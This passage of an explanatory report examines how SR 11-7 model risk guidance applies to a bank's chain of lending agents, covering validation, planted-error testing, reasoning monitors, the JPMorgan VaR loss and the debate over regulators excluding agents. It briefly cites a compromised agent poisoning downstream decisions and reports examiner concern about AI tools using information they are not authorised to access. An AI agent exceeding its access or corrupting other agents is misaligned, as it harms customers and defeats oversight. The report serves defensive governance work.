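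But the document agent's work can be checked the day it is done, because a person can read the same form. The bank can do part of the outcomes analysis earlier by comparing samples of recorded incomes, monthly figures and final terms with answers staff work out from the documents. It still needs ordinary back-testing to find out how well the credit model predicts defaults.

### Reviewers, changes and suppliers

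Effective challenge requires independence, and a reviewer agent built on the same language model as the document agent may miss the same errors. A model from another company is only slightly more independent, according to the studies of shared errors described earlier. SR 11-7 advised banks to judge independence by "actions and outcomes" as well as by who reports to whom. For a reviewer agent, this means planting errors and counting how many it finds that the other checks miss.

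*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) explains that when a bank replaces manual validation with an agent, it usually digitises the evidence and adds automatic tests at the same time, so the agent may get the credit for all three changes. Suppose an automatic pay-slip check flags 90 of 100 misreadings and a reviewer agent flags 92. If both flag the same 88, the agent has added only four. The paper proposes a protocol for measuring the agent's contribution but reports no results for any agent, so it leaves open whether such reviewers are worth having.

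Reviewers also need influence, which the employee at AXA Rosenberg lacked. A human reviewer in the lending chain should be able to hold an offer without first convincing the managers whose results depend on lending.

Periodic review alone is too slow for agents. If the bank changes each of its four agents once a quarter, at different times, the chain changes 16 times a year. An annual review would then examine a version that lasts about three weeks. SR 11-7 allowed for this by calling for reviews "more frequently if warranted" and for validation of material changes. Deciding which changes are material is hard, because rewording one sentence of an agent's instructions can change its behaviour.

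One solution is to run the same set of test files automatically after every change, however small. The bank would carry out a full validation if the results changed noticeably, if the agent gained a new tool or permission, or if a supplier changed the underlying language model. As Narayanan and Nagaraj point out, a supplier can change the model on its own schedule, so an agent may be running on a different model the day after it passes validation.

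SR 11-7 also told banks to plan for a supplier withdrawing its model. This matters more for a chain, because all four agents may depend on the same supplier. The bank could keep an earlier version of the model available, if the supplier's contract allows it, and train staff to process applications by hand.

### Why every component can pass while the chain fails

Validating each agent separately does not show that the whole chain is valid. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, proves this with a simple counterexample. Several agents score loan applicants and subtract points when they are uncertain. Each agent passes a check that it treats applicants with equal adjusted scores equally.

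Suppose two equally creditworthy applicants both deserve a score of 70. The agent subtracts 5 points for uncertainty from the applicant with a long credit history and 15 from the one with a short history. If it approves scores of 60 or more, it accepts the first applicant with 65 and refuses the second with 55. The agent has followed its rule correctly, but across thousands of applications the bank will refuse far more people with short histories than equally creditworthy people with long ones.

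The same gap exists for wrong values. When the income agent receives the wrong figure of $105,000, it still divides correctly, the credit model applies the right formula, and the terms agent follows its lending rule. A validator who tested these three components separately with correct inputs would approve them all. Separate tests are still worth running, because a test of the document agent could reveal that it drops decimal points. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe checks on single components as useful but incomplete.

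### Measuring aggregate risk with planted errors

SR 11-7 told banks to consider aggregate model risk but gave no method for measuring it. Fault injection, which means planting errors in a test copy of the chain, could provide part of such a method. Several of the experiments described earlier used it on teams of agents.

The bank could start with 100 finished applications whose correct outcomes it knows. In one set of runs, it would imitate a single-point error by altering the income in the document agent's output. In another, it would imitate a shared-source error by altering a file that several components read. It would run each application several times with and without the alteration, then record whether any component detected the error, what the terms agent decided and whether the limits agent changed the lending limit. To test for feedback, it would let the limits agent run for several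 more rounds of lending.

The results can be turned into money with a simple formula:

expected loss = number of errors × share that lead to a wrong loan × average loss per wrong loan

If the document agent misreads 100 incomes in 10,000 applications, 60% of those errors lead to a wrong loan, and each wrong loan costs $20,000, the expected loss is $1.2 million. A pay-slip check that catches 90% of the misreadings would reduce the expected loss to $120,000. The bank can compare the $1.08 million saving with the cost of the added staff time and delays.

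Planted errors can supply only the middle number in the formula, the share of errors that lead to a wrong loan. The number of errors has to come from checking samples of real applications, and the average loss from lending records. Even if none of 100 independent planted errors leads to a wrong loan, the true share could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, which would make the chain look safer than it is.

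More fundamentally, the bank can plant only errors it has thought of. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), which builds on SR 11-7's approach to a single model, argues that people generally can't list the dangerous scenarios for agents in advance. Fault injection therefore measures known dependencies well, but it can't measure a bank's aggregate risk.

Monitoring the chain's overall results might catch some of the errors that nobody thought to plant. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of outcomes that a bank observes with the distribution it expected. One candidate for this is the index

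*M*<sub>2</sub> = 1 − *D*<sub>JS</sub> / log 2

where *D*<sub>JS</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The index is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. In a simulation that the researchers designed to contain gradual drift, this kind of monitor raised an alarm earlier than one that waited for prohibited outcomes.

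An alarm based on the index would be much less useful against the misread income. Suppose the bank expects to refuse 40% of applicants, lend up to $100,000 to 50% and lend more than that to 10%. If a fault moves 1% of applicants from a refusal to a large loan, the index falls only to 0.9998. The alarm could not detect a single misread form. A very sensitive one could detect the change over 10,000 applications, but by then the bank would have made 100 loans it should have refused.

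### How JPMorgan's VaR model measures up

SR 11-7 had been in effect for almost ten months when JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office began using its faulty VaR model in January 2012. The guidance was not a regulation, so it is useful to distinguish failures to follow its advice from problems it did not address.

| What went wrong | Departure from SR 11-7, or gap in it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pasted data between spreadsheets by hand | Departure | The regulators had warned about spreadsheets and asked for controls on data and code |
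| The bank approved a model with untested components | Departure | They had asked for testing and for validation before first use |
| The formula used a sum in place of an average | Departure, if nobody checked the formula | They had asked developers to make sure that models were mathematically correct |
| Staff pressed validators to approve a model that lowered their own VaR | Departure, if the pressure affected the approval | They had warned that users rarely challenge results that benefit them |
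| The developer also operated the model | Mostly a gap | They had wanted independent validators, but had not barred developers from running a model |
| Managers ignored or raised risk limits | Gap | The guidance concerned the quality and use of models, not the enforcement of trading limits |
| Traders chose valuations that reduced their reported losses | Gap | Choosing a price within a quoted range is not a model |

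Most of the faults in the model therefore departed from SR 11-7, while most of the behaviour that let the losses grow was not covered by it. The bank's treatment of its other risk measure, which a manager dismissed as "garbage", is harder to classify. Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to investigate discrepancies between a model and its benchmarks, but this measure covered a year of severe stress, so its result did not directly contradict VaR.

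SR 11-7's timetable would not have helped either, because the new model's annual review would not have been due until January 2013, after the loss had reached $6.2 billion. Comparing the old and new models in parallel, as the regulators recommended, would have been much more useful, because the reported VaR fell by about half as soon as the new model came into use. A drop of that size in a number used to limit its own users should prompt an investigation before anyone relies on the new figure.

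The main lesson for agents is that written guidance was not enough. JPMorgan had the resources to follow it, but the Chief Investment Office had a strong incentive to get the model approved quickly. The lending chain could have a similar conflict if the team that earns money from loans also decides when the terms agent is ready. The bank could rely less on good behaviour by using software that blocks any version of the agent that has not passed validation.

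### Whether model risk management reduces losses

Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 cites measured losses to support its advice. The regulators based the 2011 text on "supervisory and industry experience", and the Federal Reserve gives much the same basis for the 2026 text. JPMorgan's case can't show whether the guidance works, because the bank did not follow important parts of it. The case also provides no evidence about faulty models that validators stopped at other banks, and averted losses rarely become public.

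A direct test would be difficult because large losses from faulty models are rare. Suppose a large bank has a 1% chance of such a loss each year, and good model risk management cuts this to 0.5%. Over the 15 years that SR 11-7 was in force, the expected number of losses across 40 large banks would be six without it and three with it. But even if it had no effect, there would be about a 15% chance of three or fewer losses, so a halving of the risk could easily go unproven.

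The evidence is better for individual checks, such as the model comparison at AXA Rosenberg and the early check in Singh and Pawar's experiment, than for SR 11-7's whole system of policies, committees and reports. It supports copying particular controls from SR 11-7, but doesn't show that a bank would lose less money by adopting the whole system for agents.

### The argument over leaving agents out

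Soon after the agencies issued SR 26-2, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained their reasons in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies may need a different approach. She expects banks to control generative and agentic AI through their other risk management practices, in ways that leave room for innovation.

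Bowman's argument is a reasonable objection to applying SR 11-7 mechanically. If every change to an agent's instructions needed a full validation report, a bank might delay a correction that would make the agent safer. But the argument is about how supervisors used the guidance, and it gives no reason to think that an inventory or a check on inputs would fail for agents.

Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until February 2025, had objected to the old approach in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), calling it a category error to treat generative AI only as a model. Such a system calculates outputs like a model, carries out tasks like software and, like a service, often comes from an outside company. Banks have separate rules for each of these, and Hsu argued that using only one set would leave some risks uncontrolled. He compared treating generative AI only as a model to how investors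 and regulators treated everything rated AAA as equally safe before 2008.

Hsu is right that SR 11-7 is incomplete. It was written for systems whose outputs people use, so it offers little guidance on what an agent may do without permission. Knight Capital's loss came from software deployment, so model validation would probably not have prevented it. Hsu's claim that standard validation techniques cannot be applied to AI models seems too strong for the lending chain. A validator can compare a recorded income with a form whether a person, a formula or an agent recorded it. Hsu himself recommends running a second AI model in parallel and comparing the answers, which is a form of benchmarking.

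Critics of the 2026 exclusion mostly accept that the old guidance fitted agents badly. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says the regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit but created a risk by not replacing it. It argues that SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, whereas agents work in networks where one agent's output becomes another's input. It also cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent "poisoned" 87% of downstream decisions within four hours. The article doesn't explain how Galileo measured this, and a compromised agent may do more damage than an accidental error, so the figure is a poor guide to the effects of such errors.

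Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the exclusion as regulators signaling that the technology is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but argues that banks must still deal with the risks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. A week earlier, the umbrella group for state bank regulators had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

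Patrick Harker, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, is more optimistic about existing supervision. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The article's summary does not name SR 11-7 as the template. The template can't be the OCC's framework for examiners, because the article appeared on September 25, almost six weeks before that framework. The article is therefore better evidence that Harker supports using existing tools than that he supports SR 11-7 in particular.

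Examiners do seem to be using such tools. Quartz (2026) reports that one issue receiving particular attention is whether banks' AI tools use information they have no authority to access. In a chain, an agent with too much access can pass confidential information to every agent downstream. The OCC's November framework gives examiners more questions to ask about agents but sets no expectations for banks, so it only partly answers the critics.

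### What researchers propose to add

Narayanan and Nagaraj want to go well beyond the 2011 guidance. They propose an inventory that blocks an agent from running unless it is marked there as validated. Software scans each agent's settings whenever they change. Each agent gets a score from 1 to 10 for potential harm and from 1 to 5 for autonomy. The terms agent would score 10 for potential harm because it makes credit decisions without a person's confirmation.

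If one agent fails validation, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. This result follows from the blocking rule, so it confirms that the software works as designed but doesn't measure how much harm the rule prevents. In the lending chain, if the document agent failed validation, all the other components would be blocked and all lending would stop. The rule would also do nothing about the misread income if the document agent had passed its tests and then misread one form.

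The same paper proposes monitoring an agent's written reasoning for signs that its behaviour has changed. A simple way of setting the alarm wrongly flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents that were behaving normally. A better statistical method removed this problem in the simulation. Real agents may vary in ways the simulation did not include, so a bank would need to measure the false alarm rate on its own agents before letting the monitor block anything.

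De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a design that combines population-wide monitoring with limits on authority that tighten when something goes wrong. They present it as a research agenda and state that it is not evidence that Santander uses such a system. They also specify what would count against the design, such as important actions that bypass the controls or delays that harm customers.

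Other proposals focus on measurement. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that regulators have mostly offered principles rather than controls a bank could implement, and proposes a risk score for agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that governance frameworks assess institutions, so a bank can comply with one without knowing how reliable a particular agent is. For example, a bank could have an AI committee, a policy and a complete inventory but not know how often its document agent drops a decimal point.

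### The smallest useful set of additions

The evidence supports four additions to SR 11-7 for a chain like this one. First, a bank should extend its model inventory to every component that affects a decision, and record how the components connect, along with each agent's tools, permissions and current version. This takes little work for five components, and without it nobody can tell which later results an error has affected.

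The bank should also check important values against their source before another agent transforms them, and record where each value came from. SR 11-7 already called for accurate inputs, so the addition is to check every consequential file at the handoff as well as general data quality. Experiments and cases support this addition better than any of the others.

Third, the bank should test the whole chain with planted errors before first use and after any material change. The tests should include errors in shared sources, which in the experiment by Yu and colleagues did much more damage than single-point errors. Staff who did not build the chain should choose the errors, because its developers are likely to plant the ones they have already guarded against.

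The last addition is a halt before any action that the bank can't easily reverse, such as sending an offer. The evidence for it comes mainly from cases such as Knight Capital, because few of the experiments with agents involved irreversible actions. A bank can limit the delay this causes by halting only for large loans and for files in which two sources disagree.

The evidence is too weak to justify adding monitors of agents' reasoning, a single risk score or a compulsory second supplier to this set. Each might help in a particular chain, and a bank can test this by planting errors and counting how many more it catches with the extra control than without it.
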